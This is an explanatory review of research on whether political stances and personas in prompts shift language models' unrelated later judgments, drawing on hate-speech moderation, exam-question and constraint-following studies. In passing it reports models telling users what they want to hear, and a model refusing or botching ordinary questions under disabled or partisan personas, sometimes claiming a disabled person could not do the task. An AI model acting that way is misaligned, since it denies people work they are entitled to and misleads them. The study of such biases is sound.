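# Does a political stance given in a prompt change a language model's later, unrelated judgments?

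## What spillover is and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates each answer from the text in the conversation so far. Suppose a model writes an essay, at a user's request, making the strongest case for a party's plan to cut immigration. Later in the same conversation, the user pastes in a résumé and asks the model to score from 0 to 100 how well the applicant fits an accounting job. The résumé has nothing to do with immigration, and the user never asked the model to keep arguing for the party. If the score differs from what it would have been without the essay, the essay has spilled over into the score.

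*Spillover* is a change that a stance prompt causes in a downstream judgment without anyone asking for it. A *stance prompt* is any text given to the model that conveys a political position. In the example it is a request for an essay, but it could also be an instruction, a document, a fact about the user, or a *persona* (a description of a person for the model to speak or judge as). A *downstream judgment* is one the model makes in a later task whose correct answer does not depend on that position.

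The definition compares two runs of the same task. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares p(y | x, ∅), the probability of answer y to question x with no text before it, with p(y | x, c), the probability of the same answer after some accumulated text c. An empty context differs from a political essay in length as well as in politics, so a better comparison is a *neutral control*, a run with non-political text of the same length and form, such as an essay in favour of keeping bees.

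A model that scores every accountant ten points too low, with or without the essay, has a fault, but that fault isn't spillover. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point with phone cases. They told models that a simulated user was fond of risk or averse to it, then asked whether the user would pick a vivid tangerine case or a muted pewter one. Someone with no colour preference need not pick each half the time, so the test is whether the split changes when only the attitude to risk changes. For everyday choices like this one, it did in all thirteen models tested. The experiment doesn't involve politics, but it is closer to the résumé question than many political experiments are.

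### Why the earlier stance is still there

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that turn input text into output. A conversation changes the *context*, which is all the text the model can refer to while it composes a response, but not the weights. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls the context a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data the model learned from.

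A chat consists of *turns*, messages that alternate between user and model. They usually follow a *system prompt*, text from the company or developer running the service, which the user may never see. The software sends the model the entire history with each new message. When the model scores the résumé, its input therefore includes the system prompt, the request for the essay, the essay and the résumé. As part of that input, the essay can affect the score without changing the model itself.

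*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues, who used short stories with questions that the model Vicuna-13B answered perfectly when each story had its own context. As they added more stories to a single context, the model's performance degraded, even though its weights stayed the same.

A *fresh context*, a new conversation containing none of the earlier text, removes the essay, but memory features can still carry the stance over. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that Claude can write a note in one conversation, which the product inserts at the start of the next. A note that the user campaigns for lower immigration would then also appear above next month's résumé. In very long chats, the app eventually replaces the history with a summary, which may or may not include the stance.

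### What looks like spillover

Many models lean somewhat left on political questionnaires even when the prompt gives them no stance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 propositions to place a respondent on an economic and a social axis. The researchers varied wording, language and answer format over 300 configurations. Most of the models scored libertarian-left on average, though instruction phrasing, language and format all changed the result considerably. This default lean is part of the baseline, and because it varies with phrasing, the baseline run has to use the same wording as the stance run.

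The lean also makes it hard to interpret a comparison between only a left and a right stance. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT with statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, and found that the model's answers without any such input most resembled those for left-leaning users. If an applicant's score differs between a left and a right stance, only the right stance may have changed it. A third run with no stance would show whether that was the case.

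Spillover is also different from following instructions. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether posts were hateful while playing politically extreme personas. The prompt instructed the model to work strictly from the persona's perspective and said that "Your entire analysis must reflect their likely values, biases, worldview". A model that then judges like a partisan is following those instructions. The result is useful to anyone building a moderation system with personas, but it is weaker evidence of how a political stance affects judgments when the prompt doesn't tell the model to apply it.

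Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) covers ten models and ten political topics, and reports that the stance a model expressed changed with the user's choice of terms, the premises in the question and the ideology the user professed. In those cases the user has a view on the subject of the question, whereas the user with the résumé has expressed no view of the applicant for the model to agree with. But if that user has spent an hour attacking a party and the résumé lists a job in that party's office, the model might give a low score to please the user, and we can't tell from the transcript alone. An experiment can separate this kind of agreement from spillover by attributing the stance to somebody else, such as the author of an article.

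People want some carry-over. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts stored preferences by whether the user would think of them for the task at hand. For example, being vegetarian always matters when ordering food, while liking Sichuan cuisine might matter then but is irrelevant to checking the weather. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, said that a model that can't tell a follow-up from a change of subject should assume the earlier context still matters, where that is plausible. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised edition of October 2026 has a subsection headed "consider context carefully" on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

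Whether a shift counts as spillover depends on the task, so a study has to defend its choice of task. The immigration essay is irrelevant to whether someone would make a good accountant, so it shouldn't change the score. If the job were press officer for the party in question, political fit might matter, in which case a changed score would not be an error.

A change in wording alone doesn't show spillover either. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes answers in which a model adds references to a user's occupation or mood to a standard definition while the substance stays largely the same. Similarly, if a model gives a score of 71 both with the political stance and in the neutral run, its judgment hasn't changed, even if the first answer includes a stray remark about border policy.

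### A persona in the task prompt and a stance in an earlier turn

Most of the experiments put the stance and the task in one prompt, unlike the résumé case above. Civelli and colleagues present the persona together with the post to judge. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), the group's earlier work on hateful memes, also puts personas in the task prompt.

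An essay from three turns earlier should influence the model less than a persona does, because it is older, belongs to a finished task, and comes with no instruction that it still applies. But the essay may also be a thousand words long and mostly written by the model, while a persona is often a single line, which could give the essay more influence. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more, and applying results from one design to the other requires an argument.

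Research on personas gives some idea of how much it matters where a stance appears in the prompt. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) separates an optional system message containing the persona, the dialogue so far, and the current user message, and includes a baseline with no persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) varies whether the persona stays in the system prompt while traces of it remain in the conversation. It concludes that the system prompt is particularly reliable at maintaining the persona, and that without it, whether the persona persists depends on how the conversation continues. If political stances behave the same way, results from personas in system prompts probably overstate the effect of a stance given in an earlier turn, by an unknown amount.

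Researchers have made a similar distinction outside politics. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) separates interference between tasks across conversation turns from the effect of irrelevant text within a single prompt.

Geng and colleagues had models answer a set of questions, debate or read about a topic without a persona, and then answer the same questions again. This puts the stance in the model's context, as this report's question requires. But the questions covered only morals, safety and politics, so they did not test judgments about unrelated subjects, such as an accountant.

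### How far the task lies from the stance

A study's design therefore has two parts, position and the distance between the topic of the stance and the topic of the later task. Four steps of distance cover the published work reasonably well.

| Distance | Later task, after an essay for cutting immigration |
|---|---|
| Same issue | Did immigration rise last year? |
| Another political issue | Do background checks on gun buyers reduce killings? |
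| Task with political content | Is this comment about a party's voters abusive? |
| Task with no political content | Score an accountant's résumé, or add up a column of figures |

The examples in the top two rows are factual questions because an opinion question has no correct answer that a model should give regardless of the stance in the prompt. A model that has just argued for fewer visas and then favours fewer visas may just be consistent. Much of the evidence at these distances still comes from opinion questions. For example, Geng and colleagues used 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics in their reading experiments.

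In a task with political content, the item itself names the groups that the stance concerns, as when Civelli and colleagues asked about posts attacking liberals or conservatives, so the stance can easily affect the judgment. A résumé normally names no such groups, which makes a shift there the hardest to defend. Résumés used for this purpose must be free of political content, since one that mentions a summer with a party's youth wing belongs in the row above.

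Some evidence suggests that distance weakens carryover in general. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) built long conversations out of similar questions and found that a refusal in one turn made a refusal in the next more likely. Flattery and factual errors also persisted, but less strongly. Carryover shrank when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing. The study did not test political stances, so it gives a reason to record distance in every study but does not establish how fast the effect fades.

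### Four measures

Studies report shifts in different units, and a shift that looks large in one can look trivial in another.

Say a model rejects an applicant with probability 0.40 after the neutral text and 0.46 after the essay. *Total variation distance* takes the difference in probability for each possible answer, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

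The rejection and acceptance rates each differ by 0.06, so the distance is half of 0.12, or 0.06. With only two possible answers, the distance equals the gap between the two rejection rates, which here is six extra rejections in a hundred. A distance of 0 means that the two runs behave identically, and 1 means that they never give the same answer. Ren and colleagues counted a choice as shifted only when the distance was above 0.15, so they would not count the applicant's case, though a shift of that size could still matter to an employer with ten thousand applicants.

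The distance has no sign, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.34 also gives 0.06. To show a *directional shift*, one that follows the politics of the stance, a study must also report which way the answers moved, preferably for stances from both sides. An audit also needs a significance test, because two batches of answers to the same prompt will rarely match exactly and a small distance may be noise.

The *odds* of a verdict are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite verdict, and an *odds ratio* divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. When Civelli and colleagues gave posts attacking liberals to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it flagged 66.4% of them as hateful under left-wing personas and 47.9% under right-wing ones. The odds are 0.664/0.336, about 1.98, and 0.479/0.521, about 0.92, so the odds ratio is roughly 2.1. The left-wing personas flagged about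 1.4 times as many posts, though the odds ratio is easy to misread as "twice as many". For the applicant, the odds ratio is 1.28. Odds ratios can make a change look even larger when the verdict is rare. A rise from 1% to 2% also has an odds ratio of about 2, but the total variation distance is only 0.01.

A ratio above 1 may reflect a *threshold shift*, in which the model becomes more likely to label any post "hateful", even a harmless one, without getting better or worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. Calculating separate ratios for posts attacking the left and posts attacking the right helps distinguish this from partisanship, because a threshold shift moves both ratios in the same direction.

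*Cohen's d* suits scores better than verdicts. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of the individual scores. If applicants average 74 after the neutral text and 71 after the essay, with a spread of 10, d is 0.3. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels can mislead. In the largest model they tested, Civelli and colleagues found that personas from the same quarter of the political compass had an average agreement of 0.878, compared with 0.840 for personas from different quarters. The spread was about 0.06, so d is about 0.63. That is above medium even though the gap is only 0.038, mostly because the figures cluster tightly.

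Those agreement figures are values of *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects raw agreement for what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two personas each flag 20 of 100 comments and give the same verdict on 90, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.22/0.32, or 0.69. If each flags only 5 comments, with no overlap, they still match on 90, but chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls just below zero. Because kappa can fall this far while observed agreement stays the same, Civelli and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 for the second example.

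Kappa can detect differences that overall rates miss. After two different stances, a model might reject 40 of 100 applicants each time but not the same 40, so the rejection rates are identical while kappa falls. Because easy cases raise agreement whatever the stance, researchers can restrict the analysis to *disputed items*, the cases on which the verdict differs between personas or runs. Even two personas with the same politics would disagree on some cases, so comparing agreement within quarters of the compass to agreement across them is more informative than either figure alone.

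## Experiments with political personas in content moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules, and researchers have tested political personas on it more than on any other later task. Large collections of posts with human labels already exist, and each verdict is a plain yes or no, so shifts are easy to count. The interest started with training data, when Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* that political leanings in the text a model learns from carry through to hate-speech and misinformation detectors built on that model. Retraining a model is expensive, so a group at the University of Queensland tested whether a persona, which takes only one sentence in a prompt, would have a similar effect.

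### A first test on hateful memes

*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* used one model, IDEFICS-3, which reads images as well as text. The researchers picked 60 personas, 15 from each quadrant of the political compass, and had the model judge 1,000 memes from each of two collections under each persona. Personas from the same quadrant agreed only slightly more than personas from different quadrants. On Facebook's Hateful Memes collection, the average kappa was 0.863 within quadrants and 0.851 across them, and on MMHS150K, a collection of tweets, it was 0.817 and 0.806. The pairs that agreed most often were as likely to come from distant corners of the compass as from neighbouring ones. The researchers concluded that a persona's politics did not correlate with its verdicts.

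The researchers then took 40 personas from the far economic left and right and added a label to each stating its political leaning. Little changed on Hateful Memes. On MMHS150K, however, agreement (kappa) averaged about 0.854 between personas on the same side and 0.807 between personas on opposite sides. The researchers called the role of ideology "relatively minor", but these results are closer to those of their later study than the two conclusions suggest. The gap here was 0.047, which is larger than the 0.038 they later reported for their biggest model and treated as a sign of strong ideological cohesion.

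Memorisation may have hidden part of the effect, since a persona is less likely to change a model's answer if the model has memorised the correct one. IDEFICS-3 judged 90.8% of the Hateful Memes sample correctly, but only about 61% in the later study, which left out the part of the collection that models had probably been trained on. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers repeated the agreement test on items whose labels were not public, as far as they knew, and the gap between agreement within quadrants (0.831) and across them (0.828) was again tiny.

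### How the larger study chose its personas

Civelli and colleagues scaled the experiment up to six open models, whose weights anyone can download. Three handle only text: the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-3.1, and Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The other three, including IDEFICS-3, also read images.

Each model first took the Political Compass Test 200,000 times, once for every persona in PersonaHub, a collection of short machine-written character descriptions. The answers gave each persona a position (x, y), where x runs from the economic left to the economic right and y from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top. The researchers then picked 100 personas per quadrant for each model, using the score

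S = 0.6 Ê + 0.4 (1 − Â)

Here Ê is the persona's distance from the centre and Â is its distance from the quadrant's diagonal, each divided by the largest value found in that quadrant. A persona at (7, 7) therefore ranks above one at (9.9, 0.1), which is about as far from the centre but hardly authoritarian. For posts about politics, the researchers drew a second set of 400 personas, 200 from each economic extreme.

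A "left persona" here means a character in whose role the model gave left-wing answers to a questionnaire. The character's description may not mention politics. The libertarian-left examples include a graduate student who organises protests, but also a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. One of the libertarian-right examples is a department head who doubts that e-learning works. Each model has its own set of 400 personas, because their political positions come from that model's answers. A difference between two models may therefore be partly due to their different personas.

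In the last step, each model judged the same 10,000 posts from Hate-Identity, 458 memes and 688 Reddit posts under every persona. Hate-Identity is a collection of hateful and harmless posts about groups such as women, Muslims and Jews. The memes were also either hateful or harmless, and the Reddit posts attacked political groups.

### Accuracy holds while flag rates move

Averaged over all personas, accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-32B went from 0.808 without a persona to 0.813 with one, and the two Llama models also gained about a percentage point or less. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small image-reading model, which dropped from 0.638 to 0.573 and flagged only 3% to 6% of the memes under personas. The prompt without a persona was also shorter than the others, so this drop might come from prompt length rather than the content of the personas, a problem that doesn't affect comparisons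 between personas.

Those comparisons show differences in the *flag rate*, the share of posts that a model labels hateful, rightly or wrongly. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of posts under top-right (authoritarian right) personas and 36.7% under bottom-left (libertarian left) ones. Bottom-left personas flagged the most in five of the six models. The rest of the ordering varies more across models than the paper suggests when it describes the "bottom" personas as consistently quicker to flag. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, the bottom-right personas flagged the least.

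An extra five posts in a hundred could mean that the model catches more hate or that it accuses more harmless posts. The paper publishes *recall*, the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful. Together with the flag rate, these give the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless posts that the model flags. For the top-right personas in Llama-3.1-70B, recall was 0.738, precision 0.511 and the flag rate 0.315. Precision times flag rate is the share of all posts that are both flagged and hateful, and dividing it by recall gives the share that are hateful:

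0.511 × 0.315 / 0.738 = 0.218

The false-positive rate is then the share of posts wrongly flagged, divided by the share that are harmless:

0.315 × (1 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.218) = 0.197

The bottom-left personas had a recall of 0.835, a precision of 0.495 and a flag rate of 0.367, which give a false-positive rate of 0.237 by the same steps. In a batch of 10,000 posts, moving from top-right to bottom-left personas adds about 520 flags, roughly 210 on hateful posts and 310 on harmless ones. Accuracy falls from 0.789 to 0.779 because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by more than three to one. The bottom-left personas would be more accurate on a collection with equal numbers of each.

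Recall and false positives rose together, as they do in a threshold shift. To see how much of the change a threshold shift can explain, suppose the model gives every post a hatefulness score and flags those above a cut-off, and suppose the scores of hateful and harmless posts form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

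where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates but leaves d′ alone. In Llama-3.1-70B d′ was 1.49 for the top-right personas and 1.69 for the bottom-left ones, so something besides the cut-off changed. Had d′ stayed at 1.49, a false-positive rate of 0.237 would have come with recall of 0.780 instead of 0.835. On this reckoning the threshold accounts for about two fifths of the rise in recall. The share is larger in the other two text models.

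| Model | False-positive rate, top-right to bottom-left | Recall, top-right to bottom-left | Recall expected from a threshold shift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 to 0.200 | 0.687 to 0.720 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.166 to 0.194 | 0.742 to 0.796 | 0.776 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.197 to 0.237 | 0.738 to 0.835 | 0.780 |

In the smallest model, the personas differ almost entirely in their threshold for calling a post hateful. In the largest, the bottom-left personas also seem better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, though averaging may explain part of this. Each figure is a mean over 100 personas, and a group whose members use different thresholds looks worse at telling posts apart than its typical member is. The top-right personas in Llama-3.1-70B agreed with each other less than the bottom-left ones did (kappa of 0.849 against 0.911), so averaging would have lowered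 their apparent ability more.

### Agreement within and across quadrants

Personas with the same politics also agreed more often about which posts to flag. On Hate-Identity, agreement (kappa) was higher between personas in the same political quadrant than between personas in different quadrants, by 0.010 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.028 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.038 in Llama-3.1-70B. IDEFICS-3, the model from the earlier meme study, had a gap of 0.020 on memes, close to the 0.012 that the group had first interpreted as no effect.

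On the disputed posts, which made up 42% of the total for Llama-3.1-70B, two personas from the bottom left of the political compass gave matching verdicts 90% of the time. A bottom-left and a top-right persona matched less often, but still 78% of the time.

Civelli and colleagues report that every gap between within-quadrant and cross-quadrant agreement is statistically significant at the 0.001 level. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the pairs of personas are far from independent. Four hundred personas form 79,800 pairs, and each persona belongs to 399 of them, so a significance test that treats the pairs as separate observations is too easy to pass. The size of the gaps is more informative, as is their growth with model size. But the evidence for that growth is limited, because the two Llama models are the only text models of different sizes from one family.

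### Abuse aimed at political groups

The gaps are much larger when the posts are political. On the 688 Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-70B's kappa was 0.583 between personas on the same side and 0.414 between personas on opposite sides, and at least one persona disagreed with the others on 96% of the items.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged more often under left personas than under right personas, whoever the target was. The two larger models flagged attacks on either side more often when the persona belonged to that side. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 63.1% of attacks on right-wingers under left personas and 75.9% under right personas, an odds ratio (left to right) of 0.543. For attacks on left-wingers, the rates were 61.2% under left personas and 41.4% under right personas, an odds ratio of 2.233.

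These two odds ratios reflect both a general tendency to flag content and a partisan tendency, which can be separated. The square root of their product, √(2.233 × 0.543) = 1.10, measures how much higher the odds of a flag are under left personas, regardless of target. The square root of their quotient, √(2.233 / 0.543) = 2.03, measures how strongly each side favours its own. For both measures, a value of 1 means no effect.

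| Model | Attacks on left-wingers flagged (left / right personas) | Attacks on right-wingers flagged (left / right personas) | General factor | Partisan factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.605 / 0.420 | 0.566 / 0.425 | 1.93 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.484 / 0.351 | 0.441 / 0.504 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.612 / 0.414 | 0.631 / 0.759 | 1.10 | 2.03 |

A left persona lowers the small Llama's threshold for flagging abuse, whoever the target is. In the large Llama, the persona hardly changes the overall threshold but makes the model more likely to flag abuse of some targets than others. An audit of total flag rates alone would catch the first problem but could easily miss the second.

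All 688 posts in the test are labeled hateful, so the only possible error is a miss, and the data can't show whether a model given a right persona would also flag harmless criticism of the right. The published comparison also has no run without a persona, so it can't show whether left or right personas shifted the model's judgments more. Under left personas, Llama-3.1-70B flagged attacks on left-wingers and right-wingers at almost the same rate, while under right personas the two rates were 34 points apart. The right personas may have created this gap. Alternatively, the posts about right-wingers may be cruder, in which case an even-handed model would flag more of them and the left personas would have narrowed the gap.

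### Safety training, reasoning and the wording of the prompt

Civelli and colleagues left open whether heavier safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful output, would reduce the effect. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared how well heavily safety-trained models and "uncensored" ones, which have had little such training, detect hate speech under political personas. The safety-trained models were more accurate, at 69.0% against 64.1%, and personas changed their judgments less.

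It's less clear that safety training is the cause. In their 2025 preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7% accuracy for the safety-trained group and described safety training as a strong ideological anchor. In the 2026 version, they report a much smaller accuracy gap and attribute the differences to the models as deployed, not to safety training in isolation. Models that differ in safety training usually differ in other ways too, so a cleaner test would compare one model before and after safety training.

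Reasoning seems to have the opposite effect, making the personas' verdicts differ more. Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, had eight models judge about 300 tweets from the 2020 US election as a far-right, moderate conservative, centrist or progressive person would. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, are large reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their far-right and progressive verdicts correlated at between −0.37 and roughly zero, so the two personas often flagged different tweets. In DeepSeek-V3, a large model that answers directly, every pair of personas had a correlation of at least 0.41, and the far-right persona's verdicts matched the progressive persona's about as well as they matched its own verdicts in another language.

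The comparison favors the reasoning models. The researchers ran each of them five times per tweet and dropped the cases with a 3–2 split, about 9% for the two large ones, but kept every answer from DeepSeek-V3. Dropping the split cases makes personas look more distinct, though 9% is too little to produce a difference of this size. A more serious problem is that the profiles partly reveal the expected answer. According to her profile, the moderate conservative "Linda Carter" dislikes extreme rhetoric and might find vulgar or conspiratorial tweets offensive even when they come from the right. A model that reasons about Linda before it answers will naturally use that hint. The result shows that reasoning models are better at playing a described person, which is a reason not to assume that newer models will ignore a persona, but it doesn't show that a stance would affect their judgments in a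 task where nobody asked them to apply it.

Debevc and colleagues tested whether results like these depend on one particular prompt. They used 13,320 posts from Hate-Identity, balanced so that hateful and harmless posts were equally common for each of ten target groups, and tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model and political role, they sampled 300 prompts that varied in instruction wording, persona wording and background text, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "hate".

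Changing either the political role or the persona wording moved the average probability by a standard deviation of at most 0.13. Rewording the instruction moved it by 0.06 to 0.10 in every model except the smallest, where it moved by 0.22. Rephrasing the same request can therefore produce a difference at least as large as the five-point gap between quadrants in Llama-3.1-70B. Civelli and colleagues used one template per collection, so the gap they found is real for that template but may differ in size with another.

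The same personas had a very large effect on answers to the political questionnaire. On an economic axis from −10 to +10, Gemma 3 12B scored −7.42 in a Marxist role and +6.94 in a laissez-faire one. A persona can therefore greatly change a model's political answers while the model still flags mostly the same posts. Anyone who estimates spillover from compass scores will greatly overestimate it, at least for general hate speech.

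### Is the model only doing as told?

The main objection to treating these results as spillover is that the persona is in the task prompt, so the model may only be following instructions. Civelli and colleagues told it to determine whether *the persona* would consider the text hate speech, and to reflect the persona's "sensitivity level to hateful content", so the human label isn't the correct answer to the question the model was asked. In many countries people on the right are less willing than people on the left to see hateful posts removed, so a model that flags less as an authoritarian conservative may be imitating that persona accurately.

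In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), project leader Gianluca Demartini concludes more broadly that people trust AI programs to be neutral, and that the personas reveal a risk of the programs leaning towards certain perspectives. That conclusion applies to a platform that gives its moderation model a persona and assumes the verdicts will stay the same, but it doesn't follow for a model without a persona, or for one that discussed politics earlier and now has to apply a written rule.

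In reply to the objection, many of the persona descriptions don't mention politics, and the prompt had no instruction to shield conservatives when speaking as one. The model inferred that from a one-line description. But the prompt did include a request for the persona's likely biases, and favouring one's own side is a reasonable guess at what those are. The result shows how much a model can infer from a short description, which is relevant to spillover, but it doesn't show that the model would act on the inference without being asked.

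A political persona may also change verdicts for reasons unrelated to its politics. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave four open models personas based on Myers–Briggs personality types and found substantial variation in their hate-speech verdicts, including disagreement between personas. Because any persona can change verdicts somewhat, a difference between a political persona and no persona is weak evidence of a political effect. On the other hand, *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that demographic personas mostly agreed with one another and that the three models it tested flagged too much whichever persona they had. The crossed results on political abuse are the least affected by this problem, because a general effect of role-play would not reverse when the target changed.

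An experiment could answer the objection directly by keeping the persona but asking the model to apply the platform's rule, or by moving the persona to an earlier turn and leaving it out of the task. Studies of how a run of earlier verdicts affects the next one are closer to the second design, but they don't involve politics. Among the persona studies, the closest is a second test by Debevc and colleagues, in which the persona came first and the question had a fixed answer that didn't depend on politics. The model had to say whether each of 30 debate topics expressed a positive or a negative attitude towards its subject. For instance, a motion to abolish mandatory retirement would be negative towards mandatory retirement even for a reader who supports the motion.

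Partisan roles made the models less accurate at this task. Compared with no persona, accuracy fell by 0.099 under left-wing roles, 0.111 under right-wing ones and 0.026 under a centrist one. The researchers suggest that a strong role pulls the model towards the role's view of the issue and away from what the topic says. If so, this is closer to genuine spillover than anything in the hate-speech results, because the task was to read the text, not to judge it as a partisan would. The evidence is thin, because a drop of 0.1 on 30 topics amounts to three topics, and the role was in the same prompt as the question. Left and right roles also reduced accuracy by about the same amount on average, so the overall drop is a loss of accuracy rather than a shift to the left or right.

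## Experiments with personas in factual answers, summaries and hiring

Experiments with exam questions avoid part of the problem with the moderation studies, where a model that flags a post as hateful in a partisan role may be imitating its character correctly. The correct answer to a chemistry question is the same in any role. Summaries are harder to assess because two accurate summaries can leave out different things. There appears to be no published test of whether a political stance prompt changes how a model scores résumés, so the evidence on hiring is indirect.

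### Factual answers and reasoning

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave 19 personas to OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and had it answer questions from 24 datasets on subjects such as law, medicine, mathematics and programming. Four of the personas were political: a lifelong Democrat, a lifelong Republican, a Barack Obama supporter and a Donald Trump supporter. They put the persona in the system prompt and the question in the user's message, so the political text was separate from the task. They averaged each result over three wordings of the persona instruction and three runs of each.

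The largest difference was between two non-political personas. The model scored 33% lower on average when prompted to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person, with a significant gap on 23 of the 24 datasets. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, and many of them included the claim that a disabled person couldn't do the task.

The political gap was smaller overall but varied much more between datasets. The Trump supporter persona scored 27% lower than the Obama supporter persona on 250 ethics questions and 49% lower on 257 Python programming problems, where one of the three wordings produced a 72% drop. These are relative drops, so a fall from 60 correct answers to 44 is about 27%. The Trump supporter persona's losses varied widely between datasets, while the Obama supporter persona's hardly varied.

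Refusals accounted for less than 11% of the political personas' errors. In one, the model declined a chemistry question on the grounds that, as a Trump supporter, it backed the president's policies "rather than focusing on scientific knowledge". Most of the other errors looked like ordinary mistakes that a user would have no reason to connect with the persona. Even on the college mathematics questions that both personas answered, the Trump supporter got 39% fewer right. That figure comes from one wording, one run and at most 99 questions, so a fall from 41 correct answers to 25 could produce it. The programming result is stronger evidence because it averages nine runs on more questions.

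Some of this looks like genuine spillover. Nobody asked the model for wrong answers, and a persona described only as "a human" scored about the same as no persona, so role-play alone didn't lower accuracy. However, one of the three instructions told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Most supporters of any politician can't write Python, so a faithful imitation would fail many of the problems. But that is true of both politicians' supporters, so it can't explain why one persona scored so much higher than the other. The most likely explanation is that the model associated the two groups of voters with different levels of education, and the instruction made that stereotype relevant to the task.

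The persona made the answers less accurate but did not shift them left or right. The partisan roles in Debevc and colleagues' test on debate topics had the same effect. An audit that looks only for partisan answers would miss this loss of accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on three other models. In GPT-4-Turbo, only five of twelve personas differed significantly from the "human" one, but these included the Obama supporter and the Trump supporter, and the Trump supporter did 15% worse than the Obama supporter on some datasets. In a later version of ChatGPT-3.5, the gap between the same two personas reached 50%. These results establish that a political persona can damage unrelated answers, but they are little evidence of the size of the effect today, because all of these models are long out of date.

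The researchers also tried to remove the gaps with extra instructions. They told ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human, but these instructions had little or no effect on the two pairs of personas they tested. Adding relevant expertise to the persona worked much better, such as changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. However, this requires knowing the task in advance, which is often impossible in an open-ended conversation.

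### Newer models with professional personas

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They collected real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist, and then given it a task. They rewrote each request in two versions, one with the role and one without, both with the same formal constraints, such as writing without commas or starting with a title. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

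Every model complied with the constraints less often with a persona than without one, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The other changes were smaller or less uniform.

| Model | Constraints followed | Correctness in the subject | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +6.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | +6.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.1 | +8.0 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +9.1 | −0.7 |
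| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +4.5 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The figures are changes in percentage points of each scale, and a negative number means the persona made the answers worse. The last column covers unsupported details, such as citations, statistics and names. Ji and colleagues warn that personas lead models to give more of these details, but the average change was less than one point and two of the models improved slightly. Their check didn't involve looking anything up, so it could detect an unsupported citation but couldn't confirm it was false.

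These personas were professional and social roles, so the experiment did not test the effect of politics. It is still relevant because a role such as cardiologist affected the use of commas, which has nothing to do with the role. This is another reason to compare a political persona with a non-political one instead of with no persona.

Such a precaution seemed unnecessary for ChatGPT-3.5, which did about as well with a "human" persona as with none. But Gupta and colleagues measured the accuracy of short answers, while Ji and colleagues measured compliance with constraints in long ones. A persona that barely affects accuracy might still considerably reduce compliance.

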